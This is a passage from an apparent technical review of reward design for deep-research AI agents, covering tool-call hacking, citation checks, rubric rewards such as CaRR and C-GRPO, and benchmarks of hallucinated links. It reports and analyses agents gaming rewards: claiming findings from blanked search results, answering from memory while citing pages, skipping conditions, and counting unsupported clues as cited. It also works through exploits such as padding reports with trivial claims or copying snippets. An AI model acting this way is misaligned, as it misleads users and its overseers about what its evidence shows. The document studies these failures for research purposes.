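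Falling entropy doesn't prove hacking, because narrowing to one tool can be efficient. Most of the test questions have short factual answers that a search snippet may already contain. When it does, skipping the browser saves a turn, which a good outcome reward should encourage. The paper instead attributes the narrowing to early luck. Once one tool has brought some reward, training keeps reinforcing it, and the agent uses the others less and less before it learns what they are for.

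The overall pattern of accuracy scores is weak evidence against the explanation that DeepResearcher+ narrowed its choice of tools for efficiency. If it had, the additional tools should have done little harm. A judge scored it 2.4 to 3.2 points below the original DeepResearcher on five of seven question sets, and 0.8 and 1.8 points above it on the other two. Most sets had 512 questions, so chance could produce any one of these differences.

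An experiment with a useless tool gives clearer evidence that the baseline, DeepResearcher, chose tools badly. The researchers tested agents on two biomedical question sets, BioASQ and PQArefEval, before and after adding a tool that was irrelevant to the task. DeepResearcher's scores fell from 38.9 to 31.8 on BioASQ and from 42.1 to 37.6 on PQArefEval, while those of the agent trained with Proof-of-Use rewards fell only from 45.6 to 43.9 and from 48.7 to 48.3. A policy that chose tools according to what they returned should soon abandon a useless one. But choosing tools badly is different from ignoring evidence, and neither entropy nor these scores can show that an agent ignored a page it had retrieved.

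### Changing the evidence

A more direct test is to alter the search results, run the agent again, and check whether its reasoning and answer change. *Proof-of-Use* used an extreme version of this test that kept the structure of a tool response but replaced its text with the single word "content". DeepResearcher wrote that it had found the information and would now check something else. The Proof-of-Use agent marked the response as unhelpful and decided to try another tool.

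DeepResearcher's reply is worse than an unchanged answer because it reports a finding that was not there. The researchers say the contrast is consistent across queries and steps, but the paper prints only one reasoning step from each agent and gives no failure rate. The example therefore shows that the behaviour occurs, but not how often.

The test is harder to interpret when the altered results look realistic. A query in these experiments returns up to five documents, and if a tester changes one, the others may still support the answer. If the altered page contains a plausible falsehood, a careful agent should compare it with other sources and keep its original answer. An agent may also know the answer already, so it can answer correctly even if the search contributes nothing. The test is most informative when the model can't answer the question from memory and the tester removes all the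 supporting evidence from the search results. An agent that depends on its searches should then change its reasoning, keep looking or admit that it found no support.

### A reward for using the evidence

Proof-of-Use builds a version of this test into the reward. Each item a tool returns gets an identifier. From the second step on, the agent must begin its reasoning by judging whether the last results were helpful. If it says yes, it must list the identifiers of the items it intends to use.

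The citation reward $R_{\text{cite}}$ gives a step +1 if this declaration has the right form, the verdict matches the list and all the identifiers exist, and −1 otherwise. The rollout receives the average over its steps, or 0 if it never calls a tool. Used alone, this reward is easy to hack, since an agent that always says "helpful" and lists the first identifier earns +1 at every step.

The sensitivity reward addresses that. Let $q$ be the probability that the model gives to "helpful" after seeing the real results, and $q'$ the probability after the software has changed them. Then

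$$R_{\text{sens}} = \begin{cases} q-q' & \text{if the agent judged the results helpful} \\ q'-q & \text{if it judged them unhelpful} \end{cases}$$

In the first case, the software replaces the cited items with text on an unrelated topic. If the probability drops from 0.90 to 0.20, the agent earns 0.70, but if it drops only to 0.88, the agent earns 0.02. In the second case, the software replaces one of the unhelpful items with a generated passage that is relevant to the question, and the agent earns more if it becomes more inclined to say "helpful". The passage may be false, so this part of the reward may also train the agent to accept anything that sounds relevant. To save computation, the main experiments test one step per rollout.

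The last part scores the final answer. A judge rates how well the cited evidence supports the answer, and another score measures whether the answer is correct. The two are mixed with a weight that changes during training:

$$R_{\text{answer}} = \alpha R_{\text{support}} + (1-\alpha)R_{\text{correct}}, \qquad \alpha = \sigma\big(\kappa(\tau-\bar c)\big)$$

Here $\bar c$ is a running average of the policy's accuracy, $\tau$ is a threshold, $\kappa$ sets how sharply the weight changes, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When accuracy is low, the agent learns mainly from support, which is easier to achieve than a correct answer. As accuracy rises, the agent comes to learn mainly from correctness. With $\tau = 0.5$ and $\kappa = 10$, for example, $\alpha$ would fall from 0.95 at 20% accuracy to 0.12 at 70%. The total reward is the mean of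 $R_{\text{cite}}$, $R_{\text{sens}}$ and $R_{\text{answer}}$, or −1 if the format is invalid.

The following invented rollouts illustrate what this reward can distinguish late in training, with $\alpha = 0.12$.

| Rollout | Citation | Sensitivity | Support | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, taken from the evidence | 1 | 0.70 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Right answer from memory, careless verdicts | 1 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.64 |
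| Right answer from memory, accurate verdicts | 1 | 0.70 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.87 |
| Wrong answer, taken from misleading evidence | 1 | 0.70 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.60 |

A format-and-outcome reward would score the three correct rollouts equally. The new reward clearly penalises careless verdicts, mostly through the sensitivity term. But that term depends on the agent's verdict on the search results, not on its answer. A policy could learn to recognise relevant pages, label them helpful and then answer from memory. Only the support score would penalise this, and that score matters less as accuracy improves. In the table, the difference is only 0.03, which noise in the judge could easily hide. This weakness is anticipated, and nobody has reported the exploit.

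### Results and ablations

The *Proof-of-Use* agent started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, two sets of questions that require several facts. Its accuracy, as marked by a judge, averaged 67.4% over those two sets and five others, weighted equally, compared with 60.2% for DeepResearcher+ and 61.8% for the original DeepResearcher. Its lead was smaller on F1, which measures word overlap, with averages of 57.2, 52.6 and 53.9 in the same order, and other agents beat it on F1 in three of the seven sets. This may be because Proof-of-Use trained on a judge's score of correctness, whereas the original DeepResearcher trained on F1.

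The new rewards may not account for the whole lead. Before reinforcement learning, the Proof-of-Use agent learned from worked examples by GPT-5 that already followed its protocol, while DeepResearcher+ trained from scratch. Imitation alone averaged only 41.9% accuracy, so the reinforcement learning clearly mattered. But the comparison doesn't include an agent that starts from the same worked examples and then trains on format and outcome rewards alone.

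The paper's ablations, which remove or change one part of the reward at a time, support parts of the design. Testing two steps per rollout for sensitivity instead of one made training steadier and gave a higher final score. With a fixed average of support and correctness, the agent learned more slowly at first and levelled off lower than with the changing mixture. Without the support score, training became unstable and often collapsed in its later stages. These results concern training performance, and the evidence that the reward also reduced tool-call hacking is mainly the more balanced tool use and the printed example with the word "content". A count of how often each agent's answers stay the same when their evidence is removed would be much more convincing.

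### Paying for tool calls only when the answer is right

The wrong answer in the table earns 0.60 because its process rewards do not depend on the result. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, avoid this by making the payment for tool use conditional on success. Their system is a judge rather than a research agent. It receives a question and two long answers, calls tools to check them and picks the better one. Its reward is

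$$R = R_{\text{EM}} + \text{sign}(R_{\text{EM}})\,\lambda\,R_{\text{tool}}$$

where $R_{\text{EM}}$ is positive only if the judge picks the right answer, $R_{\text{tool}}$ gives credit for choosing the right tool, and the sign function is 1 for a positive number and 0 otherwise. If we take $R_{\text{EM}}$ as 1 for a right choice, a wrong choice earns 0 however well the judge used its tools. A right choice earns 1, or $1+\lambda$ with the right tool.

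Giving the tool reward only for correct answers has its largest effect on hard questions. If all eight rollouts are wrong, an unconditional tool reward alone determines the update, and the policy can learn to call tools just to earn the reward. With the condition, all eight rewards are zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. This removes the bad incentive, but also any help for a model that has not yet learned to use tools. An outcome reward alone has the same drawback on hard questions, and on easy ones it gives a model that can answer from memory no direct reason to search.

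The condition works less well on easy questions. If all eight rollouts are right and four of them called the expected tool, those four get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1, whatever the value of $\lambda$. The reward then trains the model to call the tool even when it already knows the answer. To avoid this, the expected-tool label would have to allow for questions that need no tool.

Hu and colleagues' seven-billion-parameter judge, which could use tools, was right 91.3% of the time on tests that resembled its training data. A judge without tools reached 68.0% after further training on the same 27,000 pairs. In each pair, a model had written the better answer with a source document and the worse one without it, so looking things up should help a great deal on these tests. On two outside benchmarks, the tool-using judge averaged 78.5%, compared with 78.1% for the best judge without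 tools. These results support giving judges access to tools, but they do not isolate the effect of the conditional reward. The judge also only compared two finished answers, which is a narrower task than open-ended research.

### Searching for answers the model already knows

A search adds least when the model already has the answer. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested how often this happens with recent agents by giving each model four attempts at every question without tools. A question counted as solved if any attempt was right. The models solved between 20.4% and 44.5% of the questions in BrowseComp, which are meant to require long searches. The average across six models and four benchmarks was 38.9%.

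Models with similar final scores can therefore differ widely in how much searching helped them. MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% of BrowseComp questions without tools and gained 28.5 points with them, to reach 73.0%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro started at 20.4% and gained 49.4 points, to reach 69.8%. Under an outcome reward, both models would earn almost the same average.

The researchers then gave the agents a search tool but removed all the pages that supported the right answer. They used BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed document collection in which annotators have marked the supporting pages. The remaining documents were irrelevant or misleadingly similar to the removed pages.

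| Model | Fall (points) | Solved with supporting pages removed | Solved without tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 36.5 | 8.0% | 44.5% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 23.2 | 2.3% | 25.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.9 | 2.8% | 19.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15.5 | 7.0% | 22.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 13.9 | 9.4% | 23.3% |
| GLM 5.0 | 13.9 | 7.4% | 21.3% |

Every model did worse with this search tool than with no tool at all. *LiveBrowseComp* interprets this as a sign that agents guess from memory, search for confirmation, and go wrong when they find none. That is plausible, but the drop is also evidence that the search results affected the answers, changing many for the worse. If the agents had ignored those results, removing the supporting pages would have left their scores close to those without tools. Some of the drop could reflect sensible caution, since an agent that finds no support for a guess has a reason to abandon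 it.

The researchers used the agents' logs to trace the key information in each query to where it first appeared. In more than half of the queries, it came from the model's own reasoning instead of a retrieved page, and the share passed 60% in later rounds. This isn't necessarily bad, because a good researcher also forms a hypothesis and then looks for evidence. More worryingly, the agents often didn't use supporting evidence after finding it. The evidence appeared in their reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds in only 24.7% to 32.2% of cases, depending on the model. Some of the unused pages may have repeated what the agent already knew, and the agent may have come back to others later, so the true rate of neglect could be lower.

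To reduce how much models could rely on memory, the researchers wrote a new benchmark of 335 questions. Each depends on at least one fact published in the 90 days before its construction. The facts come from six regularly updated sources, including records of films, sports matches, earthquakes and software vulnerabilities. The researchers left out events famous enough for models to have picked up quickly. Human checkers confirmed that each question had a single answer and could not be solved from older pages. They also discarded any question that one of three annotators solved within 30 minutes.

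Without tools, all tested models scored below 2% on the new questions. With search, they scored about 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, and their rankings changed. Human searchers needed similar effort on both benchmarks, so greater difficulty alone probably doesn't explain the lower scores. Recent and obscure facts may still be harder to find with an agent's particular search tool, which would lower scores even if the agent didn't rely on memory.

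These measurements are of finished systems, so they don't show that reinforcement learning caused the reliance on memory. Models acquire most of their factual knowledge before they learn to search, and a model could already prefer its own guesses before it receives any search reward. A developer could test the effect of training by running the no-tools and missing-evidence tests on the same model before and after reinforcement learning. If the final model searched more often but used supporting evidence less, the search reward would be a likely cause. A second training run without that reward could confirm it.

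The no-tools test could also help prevent the problem. Before training, a developer could have the model try each question several times without tools and discard those it answers correctly. The agent can rarely earn the outcome reward from memory on the remaining questions, so it has to find information on the web and use it. This filter needs no search calls, but it will also remove some questions that the model answered by a lucky guess.

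## Citations that do not support the claims they follow

An agent can search sensibly, read what it finds and still cite the wrong page for a claim in its report. Most readers won't open the link, so they can't tell a bad citation from a sound one. A reward may not distinguish them either. DR Tulu's format reward, for instance, gives its citation credit for any citation, whether or not the page supports the claim. A developer who wants a stricter reward has to decide what makes a citation good, and the possible tests range from very easy to run to very demanding.

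### Five checks on a citation

Suppose a report contains the sentence "The museum burned down in 1911", followed by a link. The table lists five checks from weakest to strongest, each with an example of a citation that passes it but fails the next.

| Check | Citation that passes this check but fails the next |
|---|---|
| The link exists | The home page of a local newspaper, which the agent never opened |
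| The agent retrieved the page | A bus timetable that the agent opened while looking for something else |
| The page is on topic | The museum's opening hours, with no mention of a fire |
| The page supports the claim | An anonymous travel blog that gives the year as 1911 |
| The source is reliable | None, but a respected city history with a misprinted year would pass all five and the claim would still be false |

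The order isn't perfectly strict. A model may remember an article from its original training and cite the right address, so the page supports the claim even though the agent never retrieved it. A page can also change after the agent cites it.

Stronger citation checks take more work. Software can test whether a link works with one request, and whether the agent retrieved the page by comparing the link with the search log. Checking whether the page is on topic and supports the claim requires a judge to read it, and there is no simple test of whether the source is reliable. The easier checks are therefore tempting to use as rewards, but a policy trained on them earns no extra reward for citing better than they require.

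### Links that lead nowhere

Deployed systems often fail even the weakest check of a citation, which is whether its link works. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the links that ten commercial systems gave in response to 100 research questions. Two of the systems were deep-research agents, from Google and OpenAI, and eight were language models with a simpler search function. The researchers looked up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. If the archive had a copy, they classified the link as stale, since a real page had gone offline. If it had none, they classified the link as hallucinated, since the page had probably never existed. Depending on the system, 5.4% to 18.5% of links were dead and 3.0% to 13.3% were hallucinated.

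Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research had the highest rates and also cited the most, averaging 113 links per report. About 15 of those (13.3%) led to pages that probably never existed. OpenAI's agent averaged 41 links per report, of which one or two (3.5%) led to such pages. Rao and colleagues pool the two agents and get a rate of 10.7%, compared with 4.8% for the eight search models. But nearly three quarters of the pooled links came from Gemini, and OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than six of the eight search models, so the comparison is weak evidence about deep-research agents in general. Rao and colleagues suggest that Gemini may blend patterns from addresses it has retrieved, while OpenAI's agent may be limited to citing pages it visited, but neither system is open enough to check this.

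The paper also calls its hallucination rates lower bounds, which is doubtful. The archive doesn't hold every page, so a real page that disappeared before anyone saved it counts as hallucinated, as one of the paper's footnotes acknowledges. But gaps in the archive probably don't explain most of the cases. Four of OpenAI's search models produced roughly 110 dead links in total, and none of those links had a saved copy. For OpenAI's deep-research agent, about 65% of the dead links had one. If gaps in the archive caused most of the missing copies, the share of dead links with a saved copy should be more similar across the systems.

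In a second set of 2,177 questions written by experts, the share of links that were dead varied by subject. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in healthcare and medicine.

Dead links are fairly easy to repair. Rao and colleagues wrote a short program, urlhealth, that tests a link and looks for an archived copy. They gave it as a tool to three models answering 435 of the expert questions. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper also reports that 1.8% of links in GPT-5.1's final answers were hallucinated, which is hard to reconcile with a rate of 0.6% for all dead links. The tool helped a smaller model, gpt-5-nano, much less, because the model kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged.

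These systems date from 2025 or earlier, and their developers have not published their training rewards, so the cause of the invented links is unproven, although the problem has been measured. Using urlhealth as a reward would probably remove most of them, but it would also give full marks to a report that cited a newspaper's home page after every sentence, whether or not that page supported the claims.

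### From a working link to a supported claim

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) scored working links, relevance and factual support separately. They found that more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% of pages were relevant, but the cited content supported the facts in only 39% to 77% of cases. If these rates cover the same citations, a model with 80% relevance and 39% support cites relevant pages that don't support the claim about as often as pages that do. A reward based on relevance would score both kinds of page the same.

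Factual accuracy fell by about 42% as the number of tool calls rose from 2 to 150. The model has more pages to confuse with one another in a longer search, so a reward that encourages searching could make citations worse unless it also depends on whether the cited pages support the claims.

An agent can have the right evidence but lose track of it while writing. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traced citation errors in systems that divide the work among several agents. In one system, AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports came from the orchestrator, the agent that coordinates the others. Most of the orchestrator's errors were citation errors, and 31% were hallucinations. A system built on a smaller model hallucinated at every stage. Changes aimed at the weaknesses raised the share of claims with supporting citations by about five percentage points without making the reports worse.

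An ordinary GRPO reward is hard to target this way, because it also penalizes the searches that found the right page when a citation in the last paragraph is wrong.

*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) audited six agents on 100 questions and found none of them robustly reliable. Among other failures, agents misrepresented or neglected evidence they had retrieved. But the researchers had chosen the questions because Gemini Deep Research hallucinated on them, so the audit is better evidence of how agents fail than of how often. Like the link study, these audits cover only finished systems.

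### DR Tulu's citation reward

DR Tulu's training reward covered retrieval, relevance and support. The agent cites snippets by identifier, so software can catch invented identifiers by checking every citation against what the search tools returned.

A language model first extracts the claims from the report. For each cited claim $c$, the judge reads all the snippets that the claim cites, joined together. It gives a support score $s(c)$ of 1, 0.5 or 0 for full, partial or no support, and a relevance score $p(c)$ of 1 or 0. If a claim has no citation, $p(c)$ is 1, and $s(c)$ is 1 if the judge decides that the claim needs no citation and 0 if it does need one. The two scores combine into

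$$F(c) = \frac{2\,s(c)\,p(c)}{s(c)+p(c)}$$

or zero if both are zero. The citation reward is then

$$r_{\text{cit}} = 0.6\,\overline{F} + 0.4\,V$$

where $\overline{F}$ is the average over all claims and $V$ is the share of distinct cited identifiers that match a real snippet. If the report has no citations, $V$ is zero.

The formula gives the following scores for some invented reports. A trivial claim here is one that needs no citation, such as "Solar panels turn sunlight into electricity".

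| Report | $\overline{F}$ | $V$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two claims with full support | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Two claims with partial support | 0.67 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Two claims citing real but irrelevant snippets | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| The same two claims and eight trivial ones | 0.8 | 1 | 0.88 |
| The same ten claims with both citations removed | 0.8 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Two claims citing invented identifiers | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |

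Two claims whose citations don't support them score 0.40 because the identifiers are real. Adding eight trivial claims raises the score to 0.88, higher than that of two partially supported claims, even though neither important claim has supporting evidence. With $b$ badly cited claims and $t$ trivial ones, the score is $0.4 + 0.6\,t/(t+b)$, so five trivial claims for every badly cited one are enough for 0.90.

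Removing the two bad citations makes the report less misleading but lowers its score by 0.40. If the report also had a valid citation elsewhere, removing these two would not change the score, since an important claim scores zero whether its citation is irrelevant or missing. A reader would probably prefer a missing citation to an irrelevant one, because an irrelevant citation makes the claim look supported.

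Attaching too many snippets is another possible exploit. The judge evaluates a claim's snippets together, so a claim that cites ten can get full support from one good snippet, and the other nine may not lower the score.

These are calculations from the published formula, and Shao and colleagues don't report that DR Tulu padded its reports or added excessive citations. The rubric score also limits how much padding could raise the reward, since a report full of trivial sentences would have less room for the content that the rubric requires.

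Shao and colleagues describe a different hack, copying retrieved text word for word to maximise citation precision. A copied sentence easily gets full marks for support and relevance, because the snippet it came from obviously backs it. They mention copying as an example of what their evolving rubrics can detect and penalise, but don't say how often it happened. A copied sentence with an accurate citation is fine for a reader who wants to verify a claim, but a poor result for someone who asked for a synthesis of the evidence.

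### What happened to DR Tulu's citations

Reinforcement learning raised DR Tulu's citation precision on SQAv2, a benchmark of questions about scientific literature, from 65.3 after fine-tuning to 90.5. Citation recall, roughly the share of claims that their citations support, rose by 20.0 points to 71.6. OpenAI's deep-research agent scored 77.4 on precision and 43.1 on recall. The benchmark's judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was not the judge used in training, so DR Tulu probably didn't get these gains just by learning one judge's quirks.

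Copying would also raise both measures, so the gains don't rule it out. A developer could test for copying by measuring, before and after training, how many consecutive words the cited claims share with their snippets. The benchmark's score for answer precision also rose, from 91.0 to 98.8, which is some evidence against heavy padding.

The citation reward may be only partly responsible for the model's citation quality. Shao and colleagues continued training the model from step 650 both with and without the citation reward. At step 1,300, the average score over four benchmarks was 60.6 with the reward and 61.2 without it. Improvements elsewhere could have hidden a fall in citation quality in these overall scores. But citation precision and recall make up half of the SQAv2 score, so a large fall in citation quality would have lowered that score unless the other half rose by a similar amount.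 The SQAv2 scores were nearly equal, at 86.4 with the reward and 86.7 without it.

The long training run was less encouraging. The team switched off the citation reward after step 650 because the reward had levelled off and its many judge calls slowed training. They restored it from step 3,350 to the end at step 4,000 because citation performance had dropped. Performance therefore held up for a few hundred steps without the reward, but not for thousands, probably because the rubric judge doesn't see the cited text and so does little to reward accurate citations. The final gains of 25.2 and 20.0 points come from a model trained with the citation reward for 1,300 of its 4,000 steps, including the last 650.

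The paper prints one complete report by DR Tulu, on how a particular gene variant causes disease. Many of its paragraphs make a point in the agent's own words, then describe what the sources contain in separate, cited sentences. For example, the report recommends laboratory experiments on the variant without a citation. The next sentence attributes a need for such work to "variant catalogs" and cites a page titled "Total 90 pathogenic variants reported for Spinocerebellar ataxia type 6". That title doesn't mention a need for experiments, though the page itself might. A reader could easily assume that the citation also covers the recommendation.

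Judges can also mistake relevance for support. In the genetics evaluation, the judge's instructions were to count a source as supporting a claim if only its title was available and the title suggested the paper was likely to be relevant. This is a sensible way to handle missing text, but it can credit an on-topic source that doesn't support the claim.

### Checking only some of the conditions

Every citation in an answer can be accurate even if the agent did only a fraction of the research. *Chaining the Evidence* describes this shortcut in agents trained on long, indirect questions. One question starts with a charity that raises money for three health organisations. It leads through a hospital, a city known for its stone buildings, a bus depot and a highway to a scenic road, and asks who took over the road in the early 1970s. The answer is Ontario's St. Lawrence Parks Commission.

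An agent with 30 billion parameters, trained only on outcome rewards, gave the right answer after 21 rounds, but its last reasoning step shows that it had not identified the city. It guessed Ottawa or St. Paul (the city is Kingston), then decided that a citation for the transfer of the road was enough. It had used only the last few clues. The outcome reward was 1, and a reward that scores citations claim by claim would probably also be high, because the agent cited a page on the road for its main claim.

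The shortcut works efficiently only when the last clues point to a single answer. In a BrowseComp question about a pair of married spies, the same agent had to find the nationality of a journalist whom one of the spies had helped with research for a novel. After 37 rounds, it picked David Ignatius, an American who writes spy novels, and answered "American". It cited his Wikipedia biography, which correctly describes him as an American journalist, but the journalist in the question was Godfrey Blunden, an Australian.

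### Rewarding a connected chain of evidence

To discourage the shortcut, *Chaining the Evidence* introduces citation-aware rubric rewards (CaRR). Before training, a language model breaks each question into simple statements, with placeholders for the people, places and things that the agent has to find. For example, the question "Which museum was founded by a botanist born in a port town that hosted a chess tournament won by a schoolteacher?" could become four statements:

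1. Botanist $E_1$ founded museum $E_0$.
2. $E_1$ was born in port town $E_2$.
3. $E_2$ hosted chess tournament $E_3$.
4. Schoolteacher $E_4$ won $E_3$.

These statements stay the same throughout training and serve as the rubric. After a rollout, the software scores the final response in three steps.

First, a judge looks for the name of each hidden entity in the response. A statement remains eligible for credit only if the response names every hidden entity in it. The names don't have to match the ones used to write the question, so an agent can get credit for reaching an answer through different entities if they are well supported.

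Next, the software extracts up to 20 of the links that the response cites and collects the text that the agent retrieved from those pages. A link that the agent never retrieved contributes no text. The judge then decides whether the collected text fully supports each statement with the names filled in. The limit of 20 is meant to stop the agent from citing a huge number of pages to raise the chance that one of them supports each statement.

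Finally, the software checks which supported statements connect to the answer. It links two statements if they share an entity and follows the links outwards from $E_0$. The reward is the number of statements it reaches divided by the total number of statements.

Suppose the agent names all five entities in the museum example, and the pages it cites support every statement except the second. It has evidence that the botanist founded the museum and that a schoolteacher won a chess tournament in some port town, but nothing connects the botanist to that town. The software reaches only the first statement, so the reward is 1/4. Without the connection check, the reward would be 3/4, and the agent could earn that much by naming any schoolteacher who won a chess tournament in a port town.

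CaRR pools the text from all the cited pages, so it doesn't check whether each claim cites the right one. An agent could swap the links for the museum and the tournament and still receive the full reward. *DeepTRACE*, a framework for auditing research agents, records which sources each statement cites in one matrix and which sources support it in another. Comparing the two matrices would reveal the swap. DR Tulu's reward would also catch it, because it checks each claim against the snippets attached to that claim.

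### A bonus for correct answers only

The training algorithm, C-GRPO, combines the rubric reward with the usual outcome reward:

$$R_i = (1-\alpha)\,O_i + \alpha\,O_i\,\hat{C}_i$$

Here $O_i$ is 1 if rollout $i$ gives the right answer and 0 if it doesn't, $\hat{C}_i$ is its rubric reward divided by the highest rubric reward in the group, and $\alpha$ is 0.3. A right answer gets a reward between 0.7 and 1, while a wrong answer gets 0 however well the agent documents it. Hu, Shi and colleagues put the same kind of condition on their judge's reward for tool use.

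The bonus does little to discourage shortcuts when most rollouts are wrong. Suppose that in a group of eight, one rollout is correct and thorough and gets a reward of 1. Another takes a shortcut, satisfies half as many statements and gets 0.85, and the other six are wrong. The thorough rollout's advantage is about +1.91 and the shortcut's is about +1.54, so the update still makes the shortcut more likely, but by less. A single shortcut with a reward of 0.85 gets a negative advantage only if at least six of the other seven rollouts are both correct and thorough. On hard questions, the bonus therefore mostly increases the probability of thorough answers faster than that of shortcuts, and it penalises shortcuts only on questions that the agent usually gets right.

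Giving wrong answers the bonus too, which puts more weight on thoroughness, worked badly. In an ablation with a smaller, four-billion-parameter model, this unconditional version scored 13.3% on BrowseComp, compared with 17.5% for C-GRPO and 14.1% before reinforcement learning. According to the paper, the score fell because some wrong rollouts got positive advantages when a group had few correct answers, as is common early in training.

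### What C-GRPO changed

In the main experiments, each model trained on 2,234 synthetic questions, with a limit of 64,000 tokens per rollout. It had first learned from 832 example rollouts written by GLM-4.6, a larger model. The 30-billion-parameter model's results on BrowseComp depend on how much text it could use during the test.

| Training | Accuracy at 64,000 tokens | Accuracy at 128,000 tokens | Gain from the longer limit (points) |
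|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 12.2% | 20.5% | 8.3 |
| Then outcome reward | 16.0% | 18.9% | 2.9 |
| Then C-GRPO | 17.9% | 24.8% | 6.9 |

The outcome reward helped at the length used in training but seemed to hurt when the agent could do more research, as one would expect if the agent had learned to stop early. However, the fall from 20.5% to 18.9% could be chance, and at the longer limit the outcome reward slightly raised scores on two of the other three benchmarks. The gains from the longer limit are more convincing evidence. Both reinforcement-learning runs had the same 64,000-token limit, so the limit alone can't explain why the agent trained on outcomes made so little use of the extra length.

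The training curves support the same conclusion. Both agents made fewer tool calls at first, as they learned to avoid rollouts that exceeded the limit and received no reward. After that, tool calls by the agent trained with the outcome reward rose slightly and then kept falling. The agent trained with C-GRPO made more and more tool calls after the early drop, and ended with a slightly higher outcome reward.

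Fewer tool calls could also mean better searching, so the researchers looked at what the answers contained. They used a subset of BrowseComp questions that all three agents had solved, with an average of 10.1 statements each. The average number of supported statements connected to the answer was 4.5 before reinforcement learning, 4.0 after training on outcomes and 5.2 after C-GRPO. The rise is unsurprising because C-GRPO rewards such statements. The fall after training on outcomes is more interesting, but it is only half a statement, and some of it could come from shorter explanations rather than less checking, since the count includes only what the agent wrote in its final response.

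This is close to an observed case of reward hacking. The two training runs differ only in their reward, tool calls declined under the outcome reward, and the agent skips conditions in the printed rollouts. Counting the skipped conditions at several points during training would settle whether this is reward hacking.

In two further ablations of CaRR with the smaller model, BrowseComp accuracy fell from 17.5% to 16.5% without the step that looks for named entities, and to 15.1% without the connection check. According to the paper, agents without the connection check learned to hack the rubric by finding entities that fit single statements but had nothing to do with the answer. This would be a second observed hack, but the paper supports it only with the lower test score and doesn't count unconnected entities. Accuracy with $\alpha$ at 0.1 was also 13.0%, lower than the 14.7% with no rubric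 reward, which is hard to explain, so differences of a point or two between runs may not mean much.

In a manual review of ten rollouts, the judge was correct on 97.7% of 128 hidden entities and 95.1% of 164 statements. Those rollouts came from the model before reinforcement learning. The judge could be less accurate on later rollouts, because a policy trained against it may find the cases it gets wrong.

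Even a well-documented answer can cite a source that does not fully support its claim. The C-GRPO agent solved the spy question after 54 rounds and cited a source for almost every clue. One clue was that a spy had accidentally revealed himself to a group of foreign officers in Asia. The agent found an article that said an old acquaintance had recognised him in Shanghai. It noticed the difference and wrote in its reasoning "but we can cite that". Its final response described the article accurately but still counted the clue as satisfied.

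CaRR also requires questions that break down into a list of conditions, as synthetic search questions do but a request for a report on the solar market does not. C-GRPO training still transferred to report writing to some extent. On a benchmark of research reports, the larger model scored 37.5 before reinforcement learning, 39.3 after training on outcomes and 42.0 after C-GRPO.

### Supported claims that are false

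A citation can support its claim and still mislead the reader if the source is wrong. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving research agents documents written to argue for false conclusions. The documents varied in style and in how authoritative their sources seemed. The agents were Gemini Deep Research, which was tested as is, and DeerFlow and WebThinker, which each ran with three different language models. A report failed only if it endorsed the false conclusion, not if it merely mentioned it.

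Agents adopted false conclusions, and how often depended on the system, the apparent authority of the source and when the document appeared during the research. The document's rank in the search results mattered little, as did adding more documents after the first. Language models recognised the same material as misleading when they checked it directly, but the agents didn't reliably use this ability over a long piece of research. Checks before and after the research reduced the failures without eliminating them. Zhu and colleagues recommend checking evidence whenever it enters the agent's notes or final synthesis.

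A reward for citation support would not discourage an agent from repeating the planted document's false conclusion. If the agent cites that document, the snippet fully supports the claim, and DR Tulu's citation reward gives it full marks. An agent that expresses doubt about the document without citing a source could score lower. C-GRPO offers some protection because the final answer must match the reference, but false statements on the way to that answer can still earn credit. A report has no reference answer, so even its final conclusion can't be checked this way.

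Adding reliability to the reward would require a way to rate sources. *DEER*, a benchmark for expert reports, scores the reliability of references separately from citation support, so a claim that is well supported by a poor source at least does not look perfect. But a fixed list of trusted sites would be easy to exploit. It would also often be wrong, because the same site can be reliable for some claims and not for others. A Reddit thread, for example, is a poor source for a drug dose but may be the best one for how a product fails in daily use. Rao and colleagues found that 18.2% of GPT-5.1's citations went to Reddit, compared with less than 1% for the other models they tested on the expert questions.

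Human checking doesn't provide an easy standard either. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) gave PhD-level specialists claims whose correct labels were already known. Working without assistance, the specialists judged only 60.8% correctly. A model trained on their labels to judge factual accuracy would learn many of the same mistakes.

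## Reports written to suit the grader

A grader that checks citations can compare them with the cited pages. Most others evaluate only the text of the answer, so a policy can raise its score by learning what the grader accepts. The easiest grader to satisfy is a program that checks format.

Shao and colleagues report that DR Tulu's shallow format reward reached its maximum early in training and contributed little after that. The one small incentive that remains is the 0.3 an agent loses for leaving out citations, even when it finds nothing worth citing.

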